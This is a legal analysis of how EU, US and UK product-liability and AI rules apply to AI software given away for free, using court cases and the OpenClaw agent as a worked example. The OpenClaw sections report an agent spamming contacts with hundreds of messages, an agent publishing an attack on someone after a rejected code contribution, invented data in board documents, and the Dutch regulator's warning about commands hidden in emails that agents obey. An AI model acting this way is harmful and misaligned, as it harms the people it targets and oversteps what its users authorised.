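The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products they place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Product Liability Directive continues to cover products supplied before that date. Neither directive's literal wording covers a product first supplied on 9 December 2026, though recital 63 suggests the new directive applies.

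A directive binds member states, so it applies to private developers only through national law, which the states must adopt by the same date. If a state is late, an injured person can't sue a developer under the directive itself but may have a claim against the state. The courts there must also interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The start date matters because popular free software stays online for years. Suppose a company first uploaded a model in November 2026. In its Cyber Resilience Act guidance, the Commission says that a version is placed on the market when it is first uploaded. If courts follow that view, the 1985 rules would still cover the model for someone who downloads it in 2028, and the new rules would apply only if the model were substantially modified. That could decide a case, because it is uncertain whether software is a product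 under the 1985 directive.

The new directive settles that software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and recital 13 expressly mentions AI systems. A free hosted chatbot can therefore be a defective product under the directive, even though it probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

Information is not a product. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company might argue that a wrong answer about insulin is also just bad information. That argument seems weak, because the directive covers software for the damage it can cause "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its answers when it runs. A developer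 who posts only source code has a better argument, since recital 13 excludes "the mere source code of software".

The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Only individuals can claim for these losses under the directive. If a free agent deletes an accounting firm's client files, the firm has no claim. If it deletes someone's family photographs, that person can claim the cost of recovering them, but not if a free backup exists. An agent that only wastes its user's money causes pure economic loss, which the directive doesn't cover on its own.

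### Open-source software and the directive

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, posting such software on an open repository is not enough to make it available on the market. Supplying it for a price is commercial. So is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, an exception also found in the Cyber Resilience Act. Non-profit organisations' supply of open-source software is in principle not business-related "unless such supply occurs in the course of a commercial activity", which largely repeats the test in Article 2(2).

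Recital 14 also lacks the Cyber Resilience Act's rule that open-source supply isn't commercial unless the manufacturer monetises it. Under the Blue Guide's general test, a release meant to win customers looks business-related. So a company that posts an open-source agent to attract customers, but earns nothing through the agent itself, may have no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and still be liable for injuries.

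A student who forgets to add an open-source licence can't use Article 2(2), but Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Both acts require a commercial activity, so she should avoid liability for the same reason as a student with a licence, but she has to prove that she wasn't acting commercially.

The directive's definition of putting into service requires a commercial activity, but the AI Act's does not. The student who gives her email-sorting agent to a local firm could therefore have a provider's duties under the AI Act without being strictly liable for injuries.

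Recital 15 covers companies that build free software into their products. If a manufacturer sells a product containing a hobbyist's open-source program, anyone injured by a defect in that program can sue the manufacturer. The directive gives the injured person no claim against the hobbyist. The manufacturer can't use the directive to recover the compensation it pays from the hobbyist either, because Article 14 allows recovery only from others who are liable under the directive.

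An injured person may also struggle to find a defendant in Europe when a foreign company releases a model for free. For products from outside the Union, the directive lets her sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative as well. If a user downloads a model directly from a company in Toronto, there is no importer. The AI Act would normally require the company to appoint a representative, but it exempts qualifying open-source models. That exemption can remove the only defendant she could easily sue.

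### Treatment that cost the patient nothing

In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Communities decided a case under the 1985 directive about free medical treatment. Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark in November 1990. Staff removed the kidney and flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for transplant. The fluid was defective, and a blocked artery made the kidney unusable. Another hospital's pharmacy had made the fluid, and the county of Århus owned both hospitals.

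The county argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had stayed within its own hospitals. It also relied on an exemption for products that a producer neither makes for an economic purpose nor makes or distributes in the course of business. Taxpayers had funded the treatment, and Veedfald had paid nothing for it.

The Court rejected both arguments. A patient has to enter the hospital's "sphere of control" to receive treatment, so it didn't matter that the fluid never left that sphere. Public funding also didn't remove the "economic and business character" of making the fluid. The county had conceded that a private hospital would be liable in the same circumstances.

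The ruling makes it hard to defend a free AI service by arguing that users pay nothing. A public hospital that gives patients an AI dosing tool is in nearly the same position as the county, and recital 26 of the new directive confirms that it covers products made for publicly funded services. The Court's reasoning about control also fits hosted AI. Someone using a chatbot on a company's servers has entered the company's sphere of control much as Veedfald entered the hospital's, so the company gains little by arguing that the model never left its computers.

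*Veedfald* is somewhat reassuring for volunteers. The Court said the exemption could cover charitable activity, but distinguished the county's work from it. It didn't explain what makes an activity charitable, but parents who share insulin software in their spare time seem much closer to charity than a county health service does. A foundation that develops tools for the companies that fund it would be harder to compare to a charity.

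### From "one who sells" to anyone who distributes

American courts reached a similar result for free samples, even though the Institute's 1965 rule applies to "one who sells". In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Supreme Court of Texas applied the rule to a beauty product that a company had given away as an advertising sample. The court reasoned that a company that gives out samples expecting later sales is in the same position as a seller.

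*Armstrong Rubber Co. v. Urquidez* (1978) limited strict liability for products supplied without a sale. A tyre failed during a test drive and the driver died. The Texas court held that strict liability didn't apply because the manufacturer had supplied the tyre only for testing. Strict liability didn't require a sale, but the manufacturer had to have released the product to the consuming public in some way. On that reasoning, a free public chatbot is like the beauty sample, while a model that a contractor tests before release is like the tyre.

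In the text of the Institute's 1998 rules, "otherwise distributing" a product includes providing it to promote either the product itself or "some other commercial activity". That describes a free chatbot that advertises a paid one fairly well, but not a student who posts a program and has no business to promote.

States choose which version to follow, and some courts still start from the 1965 version. Even that version may not protect a developer who charges nothing. Florida follows it, but the state's Supreme Court extended strict liability to companies that lease out products, because the reasons for holding sellers liable applied equally to them.

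### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The greater difficulty for claimants in the United States has been proving that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after talking for months with chatbots that imitated fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, had sued Character Technologies, which ran the Character A.I. app, along with its two founders and Google.

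The app was free, but Sewell had upgraded to the premium version for $9.99 a month, so the case was not a clean test of a free product. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, including those in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a pedestrian blamed its distracting design for a crash. Garcia likewise complained about the app's design: it didn't check users' ages, its characters imitated human mannerisms, and users couldn't block indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged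 defects.

This distinction is hard to apply. A character's stutter is a design choice, but it reaches the user as words. A chatbot's developer shapes the kind of answers it gives through training, rather than writing them as an author writes a book, so almost any complaint about an answer can be recast as a complaint about design.

The negligence ruling matters more to free releases because it didn't depend on a sale. The judge held that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, which was enough for a duty of care at this stage. A hosted service fits this reasoning well because its supplier can change or withdraw it, whereas someone who posts weights controls the risk only until other people have copies.

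Developers of open-weight models could also cite part of the ruling. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. The judge said Google had supplied no component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. The claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and provided essential computing services. The point about similar technology helps open-weight developers less than it appears to, because a company that downloads weights puts the developer's actual file into its product instead of building its own component from a published idea.

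Judge Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025, she refused to let the defendants take an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle this and other lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No appeal court reviewed the product ruling.

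Commentators disagree about how much weight the early ruling in the Garcia case deserves. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Goldman's caution seems right as a matter of precedent, since one trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other judges. But the settlement suggests that such a ruling can still help a claimant considerably.

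### Chatbot cases since *Garcia*

Most of the later cases are still at the stage *Garcia* had reached. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined lawsuits from around the state into the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve of them and reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. If the court accepts that description, it could reject the strict liability claims without considering whether a free account counts as distribution.

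In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause another lawsuit, this one over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He let the case continue because the parallel state cases wouldn't resolve every claim. The ruling therefore doesn't help decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

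Defendants have focused on the line between design and content, and the arguments reported here from Google and OpenAI do not depend on price. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's argument that a lawsuit about its Gemini chatbot is really about the chatbot's output, though the suit mentions design. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI instead argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

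Claimants can draw on litigation against social media companies, whose services are also mostly free. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a court that denied Meta's post-trial motion distinguished liability for design from liability for content. Meta may appeal. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes free speech as potentially the decisive issue, because constitutional protection for chatbot output would probably defeat most negligence claims as well. A free speech defense is therefore a bigger threat to claimants than the argument that chatbots are services.

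Other civil claims don't depend on product law. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation case against Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made. Defamation requires someone to publish a false statement, whether or not they charge for it. Several senators also want new liability for misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

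### Gifts under the UK's 1987 Act

The UK left the EU before the new directive was adopted, so its strict liability rules still come from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive. The Act's definition of supply includes giving goods as a prize "or otherwise making a gift" of them, so a company that hands out free robots supplies them.

Hobbyists have a defence if they can show that they supplied the product only outside the course of a business and, if they also produced it, that they did so without a view to profit. Suppose a freelancer builds a household robot to sell, fails to find a buyer and gives it to a friend. The defence fails because he built the robot for profit, even if the gift was private. It would succeed if he had built the robot as a weekend project. A public hospital would have trouble using the defence because the Act's definition of business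 includes the activities of public authorities.

Software is a bigger problem for British claimants because the Act covers "goods", and English judges have doubted that software without a physical medium qualifies. The robot's program is covered as part of the robot, but a downloaded app, free or paid, may not be. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability in 2025. Until Parliament changes the Act, a person injured by a downloaded agent or hosted chatbot has a safer claim in negligence.

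### One overdose, four defendants

Suppose that in 2027 a woman with diabetes photographs a bowl of cauliflower rice for an insulin-dosing program. The program mistakes it for white rice and estimates 45 grams of carbohydrate instead of 5. She needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, so the program recommends 4.5 units instead of 0.5. She injects the 4.5 units and ends up in hospital.

A volunteer wrote a program and posted it under an open-source licence. It uses an image model whose weights a company gives away to attract customers for its paid hosting. A clinic combines the two in an app that it sells to patients, and a second company runs the program on a free website with advertisements. All four first supplied their versions after 9 December 2026. The table shows whether each is likely to be strictly liable.

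| Defendant | EU directive | US law | UK 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | No | No | No |
| Company that released the weights | Possibly | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Clinic that sells the app | Yes | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Company that hosts the program | Yes | Uncertain | Very doubtful |

The volunteer does not run a business, so the patient would have to prove negligence. Posting a program that calculates insulin doses creates an obvious risk, and a court could well find that the volunteer owed the patient a duty of care. It is harder to say what reasonable care requires of an unpaid developer. The patient would have a good case if the volunteer had ignored users' reports of the cauliflower problem, but a much weaker one if nobody had noticed it and she had tested the program on several hundred meals.

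The company that released the weights acted commercially, so Article 2(2) of the EU directive doesn't protect it. It can still argue that its model wasn't defective, since a general image model that sometimes confuses two white foods may be safe for sorting holiday photographs. The directive also protects the maker of a component if the defect results from the design of the finished product, and the clinic decided to calculate doses from the model's guesses. American law is similar, since a component maker is normally liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker substantially helped to integrate it. The company's position would be worse if its download page recommended the model for counting carbohydrates.

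In the EU, the patient's best defendant is the clinic, which is liable for the whole app, including the volunteer's code and the company's model. Under *Veedfald*, it would be liable even if it gave patients the app as part of publicly funded care. In the United States, the clinic could argue that it provides medical treatment and is not in the business of distributing software. That argument is less convincing if it sells the app separately.

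The host supplies software under the EU directive even though nobody receives a copy, and its advertising makes the supply commercial. The host also can't escape liability by proving that the error first appeared in a later update, because it controls the updates. In an American court, the patient would rely on *Garcia* and argue that the program's design was defective. Her claim is arguably stronger than Garcia's, since a dose of 4.5 units is a calculation and hard to call an idea or expression. The UK Act is the hardest to apply to the host, because it is hard to say that the company supplied goods when the patient only visited a web page.

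Any of the four could also argue that the patient should have noticed the mistake. The EU directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if she was also at fault. An experienced patient who injects a dose meant for rice when she knows she is eating cauliflower might lose part of her claim, unless the app showed her only the dose and not the food it had identified.

If the patient had downloaded the program directly from the volunteer and nobody had been careless, she would probably have to bear the loss herself. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but doesn't require them to. There is good reason not to bankrupt a volunteer who earns nothing from sales, but the patient's hospital bill is the same whoever wrote the code. A public scheme would be a better way to help her than making hobbyists strictly liable.

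### Do licence disclaimers hold?

Almost every open-source licence has a disclaimer. The MIT licence supplies software "as is" and disclaims all liability, while Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires one. The law usually requires one for strict liability. Article 15 of the EU directive bars contract terms that limit or exclude liability towards an injured person, and the UK's 1987 Act has a similar rule. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 rules, disclaimers also do not defeat product liability claims for injuries to people from new products.

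Disclaimers of negligence are more likely to work, especially for volunteers. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes. That ban doesn't apply to people acting outside business, so a hobbyist's disclaimer may protect her where a company's would not.

American law varies by state. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a release that a non-profit research hospital required a patient to sign. The court relied on the public importance of medical care and the patient's lack of bargaining power. A dosing app shares some of these features, but people who can choose among several free programs and read the code have more freedom than a patient who needs a hospital bed.

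German law may protect a volunteer even without a disclaimer. The Civil Code makes donors liable only for intent and gross negligence. In 1984, the Federal Court of Justice applied this limit to a donor's duty to warn, in a case about a company that had given a farmer potato pulp to feed his bulls. German lawyers often treat open-source licensing as a kind of gift. On that view, a volunteer who made an ordinary mistake would owe the patient nothing, though she could still be liable if she had ignored repeated reports of overdoses.

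A licence also binds only people who accept it. The clinic accepted the volunteer's terms when it copied her code, but its patients didn't. A pedestrian hit by a car running free driving software hasn't accepted the software's licence either. Providers of hosted services have an advantage because users normally agree to terms when they open an account, though many legal systems let children out of such agreements. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has cited both misuse and limited liability in its defence to a case about a 16-year-old's death.

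A specific warning can protect a developer better than a general disclaimer. A warning on the download page such as "The program may mistake cauliflower for rice, so check the food before you inject" gives the patient a way to avoid the injury and is evidence that the developer took care. Against a negligence claim, it would probably help a volunteer more than the whole MIT disclaimer. It isn't a complete defence in the EU, because under recital 31 of the directive, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

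## Applying the rules to OpenClaw, a free AI agent

OpenClaw is harder to analyse than an invented example because its publisher, funding and users all changed within a year. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. The program runs on the user's own computer and connects to a language model. It takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram and can organise files, process email and control other applications. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it also acts without being prompted and is most useful to people who give it complete access.

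That access also makes it risky. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to email himself a news digest every morning. When he also let it use iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

### From weekend project to foundation

Within four months, OpenClaw had more than 325,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on GitHub, according to Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026). Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that by April the project was claiming more than three million users.

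In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. He wrote on his website, steipete.me, that he could see his "playground project" becoming a huge company but didn't find that exciting. He added that OpenAI already sponsored the project and that he was working on moving it to a foundation.

By the summer, the OpenClaw Foundation had 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities. OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its largest donor, and its other major donors include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. The foundation has hired the project's first full-time staff and kept the MIT licence.

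On 30 August it released version 2.0, which had 933 contributors (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*). The new version has shared cloud sessions, permissions for different staff roles and better auditing. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, sees this as a move from a personal tool towards one that an organisation could give its employees. In November the foundation's chief architect was still trying to win over businesses (ClawBeat, 2026, *OpenClaw at one*).

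### Who controls OpenClaw?

Statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, contradict a report by the news site Claw Times that OpenAI "now owns" OpenClaw and is therefore its provider under the AI Act. According to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026), Altman wrote in February that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support. Steinberger wrote on X that OpenAI had hired him, not OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners. The foundation's announcement, which he co-signed, states that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones".

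The foundation looks after the project, Steinberger directs it, and OpenAI employs Steinberger and donates money. Steinberger also leads an internal OpenAI team that works on shared product improvements. This gives OpenAI a good deal of influence, but a provider under the AI Act must supply the system under its own name or trademark, and OpenAI doesn't supply OpenClaw under its name.

### Stage 1: a hobby project

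The tables below show how EU law would probably classify each version's supplier. Being classified as a supplier did not always bring immediate duties, because many duties started later or have yet to start.

| Law | Likely answer | Deciding fact | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Steinberger was not a provider | He had no business purpose | Fairly |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not on the market | Open-source licence and no earnings from the software | Very |
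| Product liability | Steinberger was not strictly liable | He acted outside any business | Fairly |

The main doubt is whether OpenClaw's regular releases make its supply commercial. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, nearly one every two days, and under the Blue Guide regular supply can be a sign of commercial activity. The answer under the Cyber Resilience Act is more certain because the Act expressly discounts regular releases of open-source software.

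Steinberger's intentions point the other way. He wrote that his goal had been "to have fun and inspire people", and he turned down the chance to build a company. An authority might give his statement less weight because he wrote it when he was about to take a job at OpenAI, but it is consistent with his actions.

### Stage 2: a project with sponsors

| Law | Likely answer | Deciding fact | How sure? |
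|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Steinberger was probably not a provider | Sponsors paid for the work, but he still sold nothing | Not very |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not on the market | Sponsorship alone is not monetisation | Fairly |
| Product liability | Steinberger was probably not strictly liable | It is arguable that sponsored work is still outside business | Not very |

OpenAI's money made the answers less certain but did not clearly change them. OpenClaw needs a language model and OpenAI sells access to several, so an authority could argue that OpenAI was paying for a free product that would bring it customers. Steinberger could reply that OpenClaw also works with competitors' models and that he wanted it to support more of them.

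Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes volunteers who had to choose between an experimental hacker project and a tool that companies could rely on. Making the software more reliable for companies makes the supply look more like a business, even if nobody pays.

The answer under the AI Act made little practical difference at the time, because the open-source exemption would have removed most of a provider's duties and Article 50 did not apply until August.

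### Stage 3: a foundation project

| Law | Likely answer | Deciding fact | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The foundation is probably a provider, with transparency duties | It regularly supplies a professional product that it promotes to businesses | Moderately |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not a manufacturer, but probably a steward | It is a non-profit supporting software that companies build into products | Fairly |
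| Product liability | The foundation might be strictly liable | It is unclear whether its supply is commercial | Not very |

The first two answers differ because the laws apply different tests. The Cyber Resilience Act protects non-profits that spend all their surplus on non-profit objectives, and American tax law already bars a 501(c)(3) from distributing its earnings to insiders. The AI Act has no such protection. Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit can act commercially. This one has paid engineers, a partnerships manager and a council on enterprise deployment, and it works day to day with more than 30 organisations.

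If the foundation is a provider, Article 50 has applied to it since August, because OpenClaw can email strangers. The high-risk rules could also apply from December 2027 unless the foundation rules out high-risk uses in its documentation.

The foundation calls itself a steward in the ordinary sense of the word, but it also fits the legal definition well. Because its own engineers work on the code, it would probably have a steward's full reporting duties from December 2027. Its position would change if it began charging for cloud sessions through the app, because that would monetise the software.

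Liability is the least certain of the three because, for versions first supplied before 9 December 2026, it also depends on whether the 1985 directive covers software.

### Stage 4: versions that other companies sell

Other companies began building on OpenClaw within months. Fudan University counts more than a dozen major Chinese companies with compatible products or services by late March. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's models and security software, and Microsoft Scout, a set of always-on workplace agents, uses OpenClaw's code. According to UT Austin's *Eight Weeks from Side Project to Enterprise Security Problem*, Nvidia turned a side project into enterprise infrastructure.

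Suppose a company in Vienna rents out ready-made OpenClaw agents under its own brand for €20 a month.

| Law | Likely answer | Deciding fact | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The company is a provider | It sells the system under its own name | Very |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covered if customers install an app that depends on the service, otherwise probably not | Whether customers receive any software to run | Fairly |
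| Product liability | The company is strictly liable for defects | It supplies software commercially, and hosting counts | Very, for versions first supplied after 9 December 2026 |

The company's liability extends to code it didn't write, including whatever a volunteer contributed to version 2.0.

In the United States, someone injured by OpenClaw would have a better claim against Steinberger or the foundation in negligence than in strict liability. A company that sells a version would probably argue, as OpenAI does, that it supplies a service rather than a product.

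### The Dutch warning and what followed

On 12 February 2026, three days before Altman announced Steinberger's move, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold private or confidential data. According to PPC Land, the authority said that about a fifth of the available plug-ins appeared to contain malware that steals passwords or cryptocurrency. It also said that attackers could hide commands in a web page or email, which the agent might then carry out as if they came from its user. The authority asked parents to check whether their children had installed such an agent at home.

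It also called for clarification that the AI Act covers these agents, so that unsafe ones could be kept off the market. In November 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already reported doubts about whether agents always count as AI systems.

On 29 April, Dutch state secretary Aerdts answered questions from a member of parliament, explaining that the Act covers autonomous assistants through its rules for high-risk uses, its transparency rules for assistants that send emails or post online, and its duties on the models behind them (Zwinkels and Aerdts (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*). Aerdts also repeated the warning about OpenClaw by name.

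The European Commission had updated its official answers to cover agents by 12 May, according to a law firm's note, ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

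The Dutch authority therefore got most of the clarification it wanted, but less protection than it may have hoped for. Only the AI Act's transparency rules and prohibitions apply to an open-source agent that isn't high-risk, and neither covers malware in plug-ins or hidden commands in emails. The Cyber Resilience Act is better suited to those problems, but it imposes few duties on stewards. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) also finds critical gaps in the AI Act's treatment of agents, including on misuse and privacy.

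The authority may enforce some of these rules itself. The Dutch government's supervision plan, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), puts it in charge of the AI Act's transparency rules and prohibitions, and of many high-risk uses.

### Data protection duties for whoever runs the agent

The Dutch authority didn't have to wait for an answer about the AI Act, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applied to many of OpenClaw's users. Processing personal data, which includes reading, storing or forwarding it, triggers the GDPR. It makes no difference how the user obtained the software or what they paid for it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

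Suppose an accounting firm in Utrecht connects OpenClaw to its mailbox. The firm is the controller for its clients' data and needs a legal basis for what the agent does with that data. It must take appropriate security measures and, if a breach puts people at risk, normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the agent sends the emails to a model hosted by another company, the firm will usually need a data processing contract with that company. The foundation is probably not a controller for any of this data, since the emails never reach it.

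The firm can't blame the agent's autonomy either. In the same month as the Dutch warning, the Spanish authority, the AEPD, published a guide called *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the authority's position is that whoever deploys an agent and decides what it is for remains legally responsible for the processing, even if the agent chooses the individual steps.

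This is less harsh than it may seem for a small firm that can't fix OpenClaw's security flaws, because the firm chose to connect its mailbox and could have tried the agent on a spare computer with no client data.

People who use OpenClaw only for personal or household purposes are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover a company that hosts the agent for them, and it has limits for users. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a woman who put information about her colleagues on a public web page had gone beyond household activity. Tech Policy Press describes an OpenClaw agent that wrote and published an attack after a software contribution was rejected. If the agent's owner lived in the EU and the attack named someone, the owner could have trouble relying on the exemption.

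### A refund of $0

One user asked Steinberger for a refund after OpenClaw put wrong figures, invented data and miscalculations into confidential board documents. The user had spent more than eight hours setting it up and more time correcting the results, according to Claw Times, retelling a Business Insider report. The user had paid nothing for OpenClaw, and Steinberger offered a refund of $0. When a commenter pointed out that many countries allow claims for damages, he referred to the licence, which supplies the software "as is".

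A refund returns the price, which is zero for free software, but compensation depends on the harm. The most common mistake about free software is to assume that the zero refund settles every legal question. Steinberger probably owed this user nothing, but mainly because the EU's liability directives don't cover purely financial loss or damage to professional documents. If the company in Vienna offered its agent as a free trial in 2027 and the agent destroyed a customer's personal files, the refund would still be zero, but the company could owe compensation.

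The user may also have had duties. Board documents often contain personal data about staff, and a company that gives such documents to an agent is responsible for the agent's processing of that data even if the agent was free.

### Assessing OpenClaw only once

Another common mistake is to assess a free agent once and then rely on the result. Suppose the firm in Utrecht looked into OpenClaw in January 2026 and reasonably recorded it as a hobby project with no provider under the AI Act. By December, a foundation with paid staff publishes the agent and is probably a provider, and Article 50 applies. Version 2.0 also lets several employees share a session, so a permissions mistake could show one client's data to staff who shouldn't see it.

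The firm is a deployer while it uses OpenClaw on its own mailbox, but it becomes a provider if it puts its logo on the agent and gives it to clients to attract business, even though it charges nothing.

Later changes don't affect the status of earlier versions. A version that Steinberger first posted as a hobby in January was not placed on the market then, and the foundation's later efforts to attract businesses don't make it his commercial product. If the foundation supplies a new version, that needs a fresh assessment, as does any version first supplied after 9 December 2026, when the new liability rules take over. The GDPR differs because its trigger recurs. If the firm still runs the January version, it has to keep the data secure every day, including against flaws nobody knew about when it first checked.

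## How lawmakers could cover free release

OpenClaw is hard to classify partly because of how legislators worded existing laws, and they can word new ones differently. When they draft a duty, they choose which act triggers it and who owes it. Each choice covers some free releases and misses others. Three American states have adopted a trigger that applies regardless of price, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

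### Five test cases

Five invented developers, none of whom charges for their model or agent, make the options easier to compare:

- **A company** with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights under an open-source licence. It earns nothing from the model.
- **A student** posts an email-sorting agent that runs on another company's model.
- **A university** in Boston trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and posts the weights with a paper.
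- **A non-profit laboratory** that lives on $300 million a year in donations trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It sends the weights privately to three companies, which use them to look for flaws in their own software.
- **A start-up** with $5 billion from investors and no revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. Only its own staff use it.

The table shows who would have duties under five possible triggers, before any exemptions.

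| Trigger | Company | Student | University | Laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial supply, with monetisation defined | Depends on the definition | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Any release to someone else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute above 10^26 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting a release or building on it | Only hosts and integrators | Only hosts and integrators | Only hosts and integrators | Only the recipients, if they build products with it | No |
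| Preparing to release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if duties start with training |

### A clearer definition of monetisation

A legislature could keep the EU's commercial activity test and define more precisely when a free release counts as commercial. The EU's cybersecurity, AI and liability rules already do this, but they differ on details such as personal data and non-profits. One shared definition would help an organization like the OpenClaw Foundation, which is probably a provider under the AI Act but not a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. Non-profits outside the definition could still have light duties like those of the EU's open-source stewards.

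Cases are difficult when the developer gains something other than income. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes why a large firm might give a model away. Working openly attracts talented researchers. Outside developers improve the firm's technology without pay, and the firm can build their improvements into its products. A free model can also destroy the market for a rival's paid one, a practice some commentators call "AI dumping".

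The company in the first test case might want all of these. If the law counts only money or data that the developer receives through the model, the company has no duties. If the law counts any business advantage, it covers the company but may also cover the student once her project helps her find a job, as OpenClaw did for Peter Steinberger. Legislators could avoid that by applying the broad definition only to businesses. But a company could then avoid the duties by paying a foundation to release the model, so the definition would also need a rule about sponsors.

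### Release as the trigger

California took a different approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The act, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying", or for combining with other software. The New York State Assembly's (2026) bill amending the RAISE Act defines "deploy" in the same words. Both definitions apply regardless of price, licence or purpose, so they cover a public download, a free chatbot and the laboratory's private email to three companies.

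Both laws exclude sharing a model primarily for "developing or evaluating" it, so a developer can let outside testers examine a model before release. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) extends the exclusion to "researching" the model.

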